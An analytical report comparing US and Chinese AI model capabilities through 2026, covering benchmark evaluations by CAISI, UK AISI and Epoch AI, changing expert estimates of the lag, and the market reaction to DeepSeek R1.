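CAISI (2025) next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release in November 2025, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. On tasks where a model has to act in many steps, such as repairing software, it was still behind Opus 4, which was more than five months older. The evaluation also included the original R1, whose gap with GPT-5 varied widely by test. R1 scored 87.5 percent to GPT-5's 89.8 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, but 16.7 percent to GPT-5's 73.5 on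 Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Some gap was to be expected because GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1, but an analyst who had only the MMLU-Pro scores would have seen almost none.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) gave it 800 points and concluded that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind. The strongest American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, had 1,260. The difference of 460 points works out as:

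10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

So GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times V4's, though given CAISI's reported margins of error, the factor could be anywhere from about 11 to 18. On a task that V4 solves half the time, V4's odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, which is a 93 percent success rate. On a harder task that V4 solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 percent of the time. The two models look almost the same on an easy task that V4 solves 95 percent of the time, because GPT-5.5 solves it more than 99 percent of the time.

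The scores on individual benchmarks, in percent, look less dramatic:

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in public software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
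| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench, private | Rewrite a program in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |

On PortBench, for example, the overall scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 4.5 times as high as V4's, not 14 times. This is partly because benchmarks include tasks that are easy or nearly impossible for both models, which dilute the difference. The formula also assumes that a model has one general ability, but V4 is close to the frontier in mathematics and science and far from it in hacking and abstract puzzles. The eight-month lag is an average over these fields.

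Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it was level with Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2.

There is little evidence that the drop in measured lag from eight months to six reflects fast progress, even though V4 had come out less than two months before. The two models are nearly tied on most of the tests they share. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on SWE-bench Verified to V4's 74, and 42 on PortBench to V4's 44. The only visible gain is in hacking, from an estimated 32 percent to 39. The GLM-5.2 results also include no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 had done poorly. Leaving out such a field tends to shorten the measured lag of any Chinese model with the same weakness.

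Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it together, but only on cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases. The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 and clearly behind the frontier, but its overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error, so it does not support an estimate of the lag in months.

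### Measures that show a smaller gap

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, published the best-known figures showing a nearly closed gap. It compared the top American and Chinese models on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question. The 2025 edition reported that the American lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The 2026 edition put the lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and reported that the two countries had traded first place since early 2025. But according to the State of AI Report, another annual survey, no Chinese model had taken and held first place on LMArena by mid-2026.

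A percentage lead in LMArena ratings doesn't mean much, because the ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentages without changing any model. With ratings near 1,400, a lead of 1.7 percent is about 24 points, which means voters prefer the leading model about 53 times in 100. This small difference in preference is little evidence of whether the models can do difficult work, because most visitors don't ask for any. The timing is more useful, since almost all of the narrowing took place in the 13 months up to R1 and the gap was slightly wider a year later.

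Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, also measured the gap in percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a report on the site ChinaTechNews, gives its figures as 10 to 15 percent on average over the preceding year, 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, after GLM-5.2 took first place in a ranking of coding agents. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, a record low. These percentages can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the best score was rising. But if the figures are right, the gap narrowed in the middle of 2026, well over a year after R1.

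Chinese developers' own benchmark results show an even smaller lag. DeepSeek's results put V4 about level with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were then two months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index. Seven months later, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated the figures to four months and 8 points. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, so many people quote these numbers as the Chinese lag. But the open-weight group also includes American models such as Meta's Llama, and adding models to a group can only shorten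 its lag. The seven-month average for China also includes the long time Chinese models took to match GPT-4. For 2026, when the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, the four-month figure is a reasonable estimate of the Chinese lag on this index.

Before it tested K3, UK AISI measured the lag in cybersecurity alone. *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark, quotes its finding that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, both Chinese, so this too compares China with the US. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 came closest to Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months before it. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did worse on that attack than a model released seven months before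 it that had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity.

This is the best evidence that the lag shrank at some point, because the institute used the same kind of test throughout and the whole range fell by two to three months. But the change came in 2026, after R1 and its successors had been six to ten months behind for a year.

### Why the measures disagree

Kimi K3's measured lag depends on which index is used. Within days of its release, the blogger scaling01 estimated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, about three times as long. K3's preliminary score of 155.5 on Epoch's index put it between two OpenAI models from early 2026. The blogger calculated that score from the first available results, some from Epoch AI and some from Moonshot, so it could still change.

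The difference lies in the tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese developers have concentrated on, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. The index also does not adjust for the difficulty of each benchmark. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had no cybersecurity and hardly any advanced mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. An employer who wants cheap help with everyday programming could sensibly prefer the Artificial Analysis figure, but a broader and harder set of tests is better for judging whether Chinese labs can do what American ones can.

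The gap is wider still on private tests. A company can tune a model towards public benchmarks, and the questions may also leak into the training data by accident. CAISI's results for V4 on two software tests fit that explanation. V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 34 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Similarly, GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public test and 19 points behind on the private one.

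Secrecy is at most part of the explanation. The hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond are public, and V4 was 39 points behind on them. PortBench may also be a harder test, since it requires a model to rebuild an entire program instead of fixing one fault. Chinese models seem to be weaker at long, unfamiliar tasks, and public benchmarks contain few of those. CAISI's own figures support DeepSeek's claim that V4 equals Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, where V4 is level or slightly ahead, but contradict it in every other field.

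The measured lag also depends on whether models that aren't publicly available are counted. Anthropic staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, from 24 February 2026. The company gave it to selected organisations on 7 April and released a related model, Fable 5, to the public only in June. In *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum commenter noted that Moonshot's K2.6, from April, scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, scored 53. Those scores suggest a gap of less than two months, but the commenter thought the true gap was about six months if Mythos was counted.

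Outsiders can consistently measure only the lag between public releases, which understates the gap between laboratories if American companies hold models back longer than Chinese companies do. The size of this bias also varies. When a US company delays a release for safety testing, the measured Chinese lag shrinks even if Chinese development hasn't sped up.

scaling01 also distinguished two questions that people tend to mix up. Looking backward, one asks how long ago the Americans were where the Chinese are now. Looking forward, one asks how long the Chinese will need to reach the present American level. For K3 the backward answer was about five months. For the forward answer, the blogger estimated Mythos Preview at 161 on Epoch's index and extended the Chinese trend line, which reaches 161 in March 2027, or 11 months after the April release. The steeper trends of individual companies gave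 about nine months. These are extrapolations from short series and could be badly wrong. But the forward lag will be longer than the backward one whenever the Americans have recently sped up, because the faster stretch is the part the Chinese still have to cover.

The same acceleration explains how the lag can hold steady while the score gap grows. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. The conversion is roughly:

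lag in months = 12 × score gap ÷ yearly rise of the frontier

A seven-month lag equals a gap of 3.5 points when the frontier advances 6 points a year, and about 8 points when it advances 14. DeepSeek took 14 months to reach GPT-4's level, but the frontier hardly moved in that time, so V2 was less than 2 points below the best American model with a score when it came out in May 2024. R1 was 3 points behind o1 but only about four months behind in time. From V2 to R1, China's lag therefore grew slightly in points but shrank sharply in months.

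The formula doesn't fully match Edwards and Emberson's results for open-weight models. At 14 points a year, the 8-point gap they found should correspond to a lag of seven months, but the average lag they measured was four. Scores jump when new models are released, so a single American release can add several points to the gap overnight, while the lag only starts to grow from that day. This is another reason to distrust a lag taken from one release.

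### Is CAISI a fair judge?

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department, and the department also runs the export controls through BIS. A finding that Chinese models are well behind helps the department show that its controls work and that the US is winning. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the September 2025 evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. NIST's page for the body, now named the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says its mandate includes assessing "adversary" systems and working towards US dominance of international standards.

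There are also technical objections. Outsiders can't check results on a private test. For its 2026 comparisons with GLM-5.2 and K3, CAISI ran American models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is the right way to measure capability, but ordinary customers get versions that refuse some of those tasks. One chart in the V4 evaluation shows only benchmarks on which V4 lags, next to a chart of the benchmarks DeepSeek had picked.

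CAISI answered the charge of selection by saying that it had committed to the full set of benchmarks before it saw the results. The chart illustrates the disagreement, while the 800 points come from the full set. The prior commitment rules out picking tests after the fact, but the set could still have favoured American strengths from the start. Giving cybersecurity and abstract puzzles a fifth of the weight each does count against V4.

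Several details suggest the testers tried to be fair. They ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced its published GPQA score to check their setup. For GLM-5.2 they used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which raised its mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent. They have also published findings that don't suit the department. CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found V4 cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

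Organisations outside the Commerce Department get results similar to CAISI's. For GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity, UK AISI and CAISI both named Opus 4.6 as the nearest match. For general ability, Epoch's index gave K3 a lag of about five months in July, close to the six months CAISI had found for GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 is at the high end of the 2026 estimates, and the choice of fields probably increased it. Lutnick's "trailing far behind" is a politician's interpretation of these numbers, but the measurements themselves look sound to within a couple of months.

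### The latest figures

In the newest direct measurement, dated 23 October 2026, the best open-weight model scored about as well in cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That lag is the upper end of the range UK AISI had found in the summer, so the narrowing of early 2026 had not continued in this field and may have partly reversed. The two organisations use different tests, so a difference of a month or two is hard to interpret.

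American models' scores for general ability have risen quickly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 166 on Epoch's index in October and was still behind the leaders. On 11 November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi K3's preliminary score of 155.5 was about 18 points lower, twice the score gap at the end of 2025. American models had passed K3's level between early February and early March, so if no better Chinese model had come out by November, the lag had grown to eight or nine months. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by then, and the lag would be shorter if that model scored higher than K3.

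## Did experts change their estimates of the gap?

Some experts changed their estimates, but the largest change came before DeepSeek released V3. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, thought China was two or three years behind. By November, models from Chinese companies other than DeepSeek had persuaded him that China had more or less caught up. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who runs the Chinese AI company 01.AI, estimated in September 2024 that China was six to nine months behind. Most estimates from the first months after R1 fall between three and ten months, so anyone who already shared Lee's view had little reason to change it.

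The table shows what people and organisations said at the time, including *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) by Recorded Future, a private threat-intelligence company. Some figures describe one company and others the whole country, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Date | Who | Estimate of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Two or three years |
| September 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee | 6–9 months for the best Chinese models, about 15 for weaker ones |
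| October 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee | 5 months for 01.AI |
| November 2024 | Eric Schmidt | China has caught up or is very close |
| Late January 2025 | Amodei | V3 is close to American models 7–10 months older |
| Late January 2025 | Epoch AI | About 6 months for DeepSeek |
| Late January 2025 | David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | 3–6 months |
| March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee | 3 months in some areas, with China ahead in others |
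| May 2025 | Recorded Future | 3–6 months |
| June 2025 | David Sacks | 3–6 months |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | "A matter of months" |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3–6 months for V4 |
| About June 2026 | David Sacks, by then out of government | 6–9 months |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek researchers, internally | 3–6 months, or 9 without distillation |

### Schmidt changed his mind before V3

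Schmidt estimated that the US was two to three years ahead, a figure reported in Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. He called the lead "an eternity" in a Bloomberg interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*. Even then, his estimate was about twice the lag measured on Epoch AI's index, where DeepSeek's V2, released the same month, matched GPT-4 14 months after GPT-4's release.

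Schmidt withdrew that estimate in another Bloomberg interview, apparently from November 2024. According to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been convinced that China was two to two and a half years behind, but "I'm now wrong". He named Alibaba's Qwen and a second model that the transcript spells "Hongyong", probably Tencent's Hunyuan, and said he had never thought Chinese models could rival the best American ones. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that he went further at a Harvard forum on 18 November, saying the US was falling behind. He said limiting China's hardware had "worked for a while", but Chinese companies had since assembled enough chips.

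Part of this update reflected a real narrowing of the gap. On Epoch AI's index, China's lag peaked in May 2024 and had dropped sharply by September. The rest of the update corrected an initial estimate that had been too high. Schmidt then lowered his estimate too far, since Epoch AI found that every frontier model was still American.

In May 2024 Schmidt estimated the gap at two to three years. He dropped that figure in November 2024, before V3 came out, and attributed his change of mind to Qwen and one other model. In January 2025 he called DeepSeek's progress a "turning point" in the Washington Post. Telecomlive's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt may have got America-China AI arms race* contrasted this with his May 2024 estimate and presented DeepSeek as the reason the estimate no longer held, although he had already dropped it.

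Others, including some in China, shared Schmidt's early pessimism about the country. Nover wrote for GZERO Media in 2024 that researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had reportedly warned Premier Li Qiang that China was falling far behind and depended on open American models such as Meta's Llama. In October 2024, Lee complained that some people thought China was ten or twenty years behind.

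### Lee's figures before and after R1

Among the people in the table, only Lee put a number on the gap both before V3 and after R1. He gave his first estimate at a private equity conference, and NBC DFW carried his remarks. A month later he explained to TMTPost (2024) how he had arrived at a five-month gap for 01.AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May, and 01.AI's Yi-Lightning model had passed it on an international ranking in October. Epoch AI counts months in much the same way but uses many benchmarks, whereas Lee used only one and was promoting his own product.

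In March 2025 Lee told Reuters, in an interview carried by The News International, that the gap had previously been six to nine months and had shrunk to three in certain areas. He thought China had taken the lead in infrastructure software engineering. He remembered his earlier estimate correctly, but it covered whole models, while the new one covered selected technologies, and a country is closer in its best areas than on average. It is fairer to compare the three months with his October figure of five months for 01.AI, which also described a Chinese leader as he saw it. Epoch AI's measured lags vary by as much as that two-month difference from one release to the next.

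Lee credited DeepSeek with using chips more efficiently and applying better algorithms. So DeepSeek changed his estimate, but probably by a few months at most.

### What close observers concluded from V3

Amodei's figure of 7 to 10 months and Epoch AI's of about six differ mostly because they count from different starting points. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier and that DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months earlier, in November and December, which puts the training runs 7 to 10 months apart. Anthropic released Sonnet in June 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 six months later, in December. Epoch AI's figure referred to how efficiently DeepSeek's software used compute, but it also came from comparing V3 with earlier American models.

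*Anthropic CEO*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, disputed part of Amodei's comparison. According to the post, the Sonnet he described as much better at coding was a newer version with the same name. If so, V3 may have equalled the original Sonnet, and Amodei's claim that Sonnet was still notably ahead is much weaker. The 7-to-10-month gap would still hold, because it depends on when Anthropic trained the original.

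Epoch AI and Amodei had both paid attention to V3 before R1 made DeepSeek famous. Epoch AI published an analysis of V3's design two weeks before its piece on R1. Amodei wrote that V3 should have made people take notice a month earlier and added "we certainly did", which is weaker evidence because he wrote it afterwards. Both regarded R1 as the smaller step. Epoch AI wrote that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients during 2024, and Amodei found R1 much less interesting than V3 as engineering. But neither gave an estimate of the gap from before V3, so V3 itself may have changed their minds.

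Sacks instead based his estimate on R1. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he reasoned that the American lead was three to six months because R1 was comparable to o1, which had come out about four months earlier. He was counting from OpenAI's preview of o1 in September. Counting from the full version in December would have given him about six weeks, and comparing V3 with Sonnet would have given him six months. His estimate was reasonable, but it depended heavily on which two models he compared.

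By the end of January 2025, the estimates of generalists and specialists were therefore only a few months apart. In 2024, Schmidt's and Lee's had differed by more than a year. Two people are a small sample, but the pattern fits the explanation that people who followed Chinese models closely had already lowered their estimates, and the others lowered theirs to a similar level between November and January.

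Reports of a narrower gap did not always include a low estimate of it. Lim (2025), in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*, reported CSIS's view that, for both AI and semiconductors, it was "unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two". This is an upper limit, so someone who believed in a seven-month lag both before and after R1 could have agreed with it.

### Estimates in 2025 and 2026

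The estimates stopped falling after the first months of 2025. In June 2025, Sacks still put the gap at three to six months (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). The White House later clarified that he meant only models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. About a year later, Sacks told the television host Larry Kudlow that the American lead was six to nine months, as Briefs reported.

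Sacks used the number both times to argue against strict AI regulation, which is a stronger argument when the lead is small. He had no obvious reason to raise his estimate, which makes the increase more believable, although a larger lead also reflects well on the administration he had served in. The new range also fits CAISI's estimates of eight months for V4 and six for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's technical report put V4's lag at a shorter three to six months.

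Other public statements were too vague to show much movement. In February 2025 Hassabis called DeepSeek's cost claims "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*). In January 2026 he said that Chinese models were only months behind and closer than many had believed a year or two before (investingLive, 2026), which describes a change in other people's beliefs. Experts who spoke to PolitiFact that month also said "months". This had become the standard answer by then, but it could mean four months or eleven, and most of the disagreement among the measurements lies in that range.

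### Whether China would overtake, and which companies could compete

Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he expected that gap to widen greatly with the next generation of data centres. Recorded Future thought Chinese models might outperform American ones at times and in certain sectors, but considered China unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030.

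A year after R1, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team was still pessimistic. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American giants within three to five years, mainly because American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger, unwire.hk (2026) reported. His estimate deserves some weight because people who build models rarely talk down their own side's chances. The same article reported that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, thought the two countries were about level in AI models. Huang had an interest in the answer, since Nvidia wants to sell chips in China.

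The Hugging Face post predicted in early 2025 that Chinese models might soon take the lead. Nearly two years later, American models still hold the top places on Epoch AI's index.

DeepSeek had a clearer effect on beliefs about which companies could build leading models. Amodei thought V3's cost was roughly what the trend predicted, but he called it "geopolitically significant" that a Chinese company had, for the first time, been the first to demonstrate such a cost reduction. Lee's view of his own industry changed even more. In October 2024 he was presenting his company, 01.AI, as the Chinese company that had passed GPT-4o. Five months later he expected only the Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to survive, and did not include 01.AI's. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025) attributes the shakeout to DeepSeek's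 arrival.

His list soon looked incomplete. He was predicting which companies would dominate the market, not test results, but he left out Moonshot and Z.ai, which built several of the strongest Chinese models of the next year and a half. After Moonshot's K3 followed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence said that the success of Zhipu, another name for Z.ai, "was not a one-off", as quoted in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By October 2026, China Daily was writing that a wider group of Chinese developers increasingly matched DeepSeek's advances. Observers went from doubting that any Chinese company could reach the frontier to treating DeepSeek as an exception, and then to counting four or five serious competitors, but their estimates of the lag barely changed.

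### The forecasts of November 2026

In September 2026, the common view was still that China was close behind the US. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*). By late November, people inside Chinese companies expected the gap to widen. They said American companies had become better at blocking distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They also cited a US rule of 19 November that restricted Chinese companies' remote access to large numbers of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

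Most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, whose report ran in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said that blocks on distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power.

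A longer release interval raises the average lag even if each new model is as competitive as the last. Suppose that every Moonshot model, when released, matches American models that are four months old. An American model slightly newer than that isn't matched until the next Moonshot release. With six months between releases, the lags range from 4 to 10 months and average 7. With 12 months between releases, they range from 4 to 16 months and average 10. The effect on China's overall lag would be smaller if other Chinese companies released strong models in between, but the same restrictions apply to them.

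The only forecast of the lag itself comes from DeepSeek. In October, its researchers estimated internally that their lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months if they lost distillation completely, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Complete loss is a strong assumption, because Chinese companies get around blocks by spreading their requests over many providers and proxies, according to three American security agencies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Taken literally, DeepSeek's estimate implies that distillation shortens its lag by three to six months.

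In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities that Chinese companies could develop with their own chips, talent and data from those that they get from the US, for example through distillation or smuggled chips. They want to know whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down for safety reasons. If much of China's progress depends on access to new American models, a US slowdown would also slow China, and the current lag would be a poor guide to how quickly China could catch up.

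The lag on Epoch AI's index had already reached nine months at the end of 2025, so a nine-month gap would not be a record. DeepSeek's researchers put their current lag lower than outside testers had. If they were right about the effect of losing distillation but DeepSeek was actually eight months behind to begin with, as CAISI had estimated for V4, it would end up 11 to 14 months behind. Fourteen months would equal the longest lag on Epoch AI's index since 2023.

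Two larger companies have publicly acknowledged a slowdown. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said that its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, attributed the delays in Chinese model development to the chip restrictions. Alibaba's statement is the best evidence that the slowdown will last through 2027, but cloud growth is only indirectly related to the quality of a company's models.

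Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, building it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size. If independent tests confirm this, the delay to GLM-5.5 may set Z.ai back less than its release schedule suggests.

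## Why did R1 set off talk of a race when V3 had not?

Expert estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI moved little in January 2025, but public attention to DeepSeek rose sharply in the last week of the month. R1's technical merits don't explain that timing well. DeepSeek had released V3 on 26 December, along with its weights, test scores and training cost, and share prices had not reacted. R1 added reasoning at about the level of OpenAI's o1, and people could try it free in a phone app. It also came out in the week President Trump took office and announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend $500 billion on American data centres. Investors worried mainly about demand for chips, and the best-known people who spoke of a race with China had been doing so long before R1.

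### From V3 to the crash

V3 came out on 26 December. In *Tech stocks slide on DeepSeek concerns*, a note published after the crash, UBS pointed out that V3 had also been efficient and had outperformed established rivals. DeepSeek launched its phone app on 10 January. A Reuters report in Dawn, *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025), described V3 as the model behind the app.

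DeepSeek's app did not take off until R1 arrived on 20 January. On 24 January, Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* estimated just over a million downloads. By 27 January the total was 2.6 million, according to Economy Middle East, with more than 80 percent from the previous seven days. That leaves at most about 500,000 for the ten days when the app had only V3. In the US App Store, it climbed from 31st place to first in about two days, reaching the top on 26 January. Download counts are rough, though. Gulf News' *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India* gave 16 million for the first 18 days, which is hard to reconcile with 2.6 million on day 17.

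Zhao (2025) found in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* that Americans' Google searches for DeepSeek jumped on the day of R1's release, rose steadily and peaked on 28 January. So curiosity about R1 began before the app's chart position and the market fall added to it.

Nvidia's shares closed at $142.62 on Friday 24 January and at $118.51 on Monday, according to Athrappully (2025), in *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. The 17 percent fall erased $589 billion of market value by Bloomberg's count, carried by The Edge Singapore, or $593.7 billion by Athrappully's, both slightly below the commonly quoted $600 billion. The previous record one-day loss was also Nvidia's, $279 billion in September 2024. Nusca (2025) reported double-digit percentage falls at other chipmakers.

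How long Nvidia's recovery took depends on the benchmark. On 18 February, 22 days after the crash, its shares traded above $143, higher than just before the sell-off, and The Japan Times (2025) declared the panic over. But by April they had fallen to about $94, which Quartz's *Nvidia stock hits a record* blamed on US trade restrictions, Chinese competition and a wider retreat from technology shares. They closed at a new record of $154.31 in late June, five months after the crash. By then Vlastelica (2025), in *Nvidia breakout puts $4 trillion market value within reach*, was looking ahead to a valuation no company had reached.

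### What investors were afraid of

Most of the companies that develop American AI models fell little or not at all when Nvidia's shares dropped, which suggests that investors did not fear America was losing its lead in AI. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compared closing prices on 24 and 27 January. Alphabet, which owns Google, lost 4.2 percent and Microsoft 2.1 percent, but Amazon gained 0.2 percent and Meta 1.9 percent. All four buy very large numbers of chips, so cheaper AI could save them money. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5 percent. Nvidia made up between 6 and 7 percent of the index, so its fall accounts for about 1.1 percentage points of that.

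These are raw price changes, and Taboga warns against reading them as the effect of DeepSeek alone, since companies were also reporting their earnings that week. Zhao tried to remove some of the noise with an event study, which estimates how a share would have moved without the news:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from general market movements

The expected return also accounts for the tendency of small companies and cheaply valued companies to move differently from the rest. Zhao added up the abnormal returns for the six trading days from 21 to 28 January. American companies that had mentioned generative AI in their earnings calls in 2023 and 2024 did 1.2 percent better than companies that had not. Across the 733 companies in the first group, that comes to about $200 billion. Companies that supply AI models or the hardware for them had an abnormal return of −4.6 percent.

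The six days also covered Trump's first week in office, when investors were trying to guess his tariffs. Zhao therefore regrouped the companies by their mentions of tariffs and found no effect, which makes politics a less likely explanation. The paper is a preliminary draft, and other news could have produced part of a gain as small as 1.2 percent. Still, both studies indicate that investors marked down the sellers of AI and the chips behind it, and marked up the companies that might use it.

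There is also some evidence that markets cared more about open weights than about the developer's nationality. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) examines yields on long-term US government bonds around 47 model releases, 23 of them open. Yields typically fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. Among the open releases, whether the developer was Chinese made no meaningful difference. But the study measured yields over 15 trading days on either side of each release, and many other things move bond yields in six weeks.

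The fear that demand for chips would collapse turned out to be wrong, at least over the next year and a half. Wall Street analysts were already calling the reaction overdone on 28 January (Confino, 2025, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in February that investors had misread DeepSeek (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models, weekly use of the leading American companies' closed models grew almost 40-fold between January 2025 and July 2026, though their share fell from 64 to 23 percent.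 Some of that growth would have happened without cheaper models, so the figures are stronger evidence against a collapse in demand than for the paradox.

### Why a month late?

Several things people said about R1 in late January were also true of earlier models that had attracted little notice. In November 2024, DeepSeek put a free preview of its reasoning model on its website, with the reasoning visible. In December, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which also showed its reasoning.

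| | R1 preview, November | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, December | V3, December | R1, January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Visible reasoning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open weights | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Low training cost published | No | No | Yes | For V3, its base |
| Phone app | No | Not at first | From 10 January | Yes |

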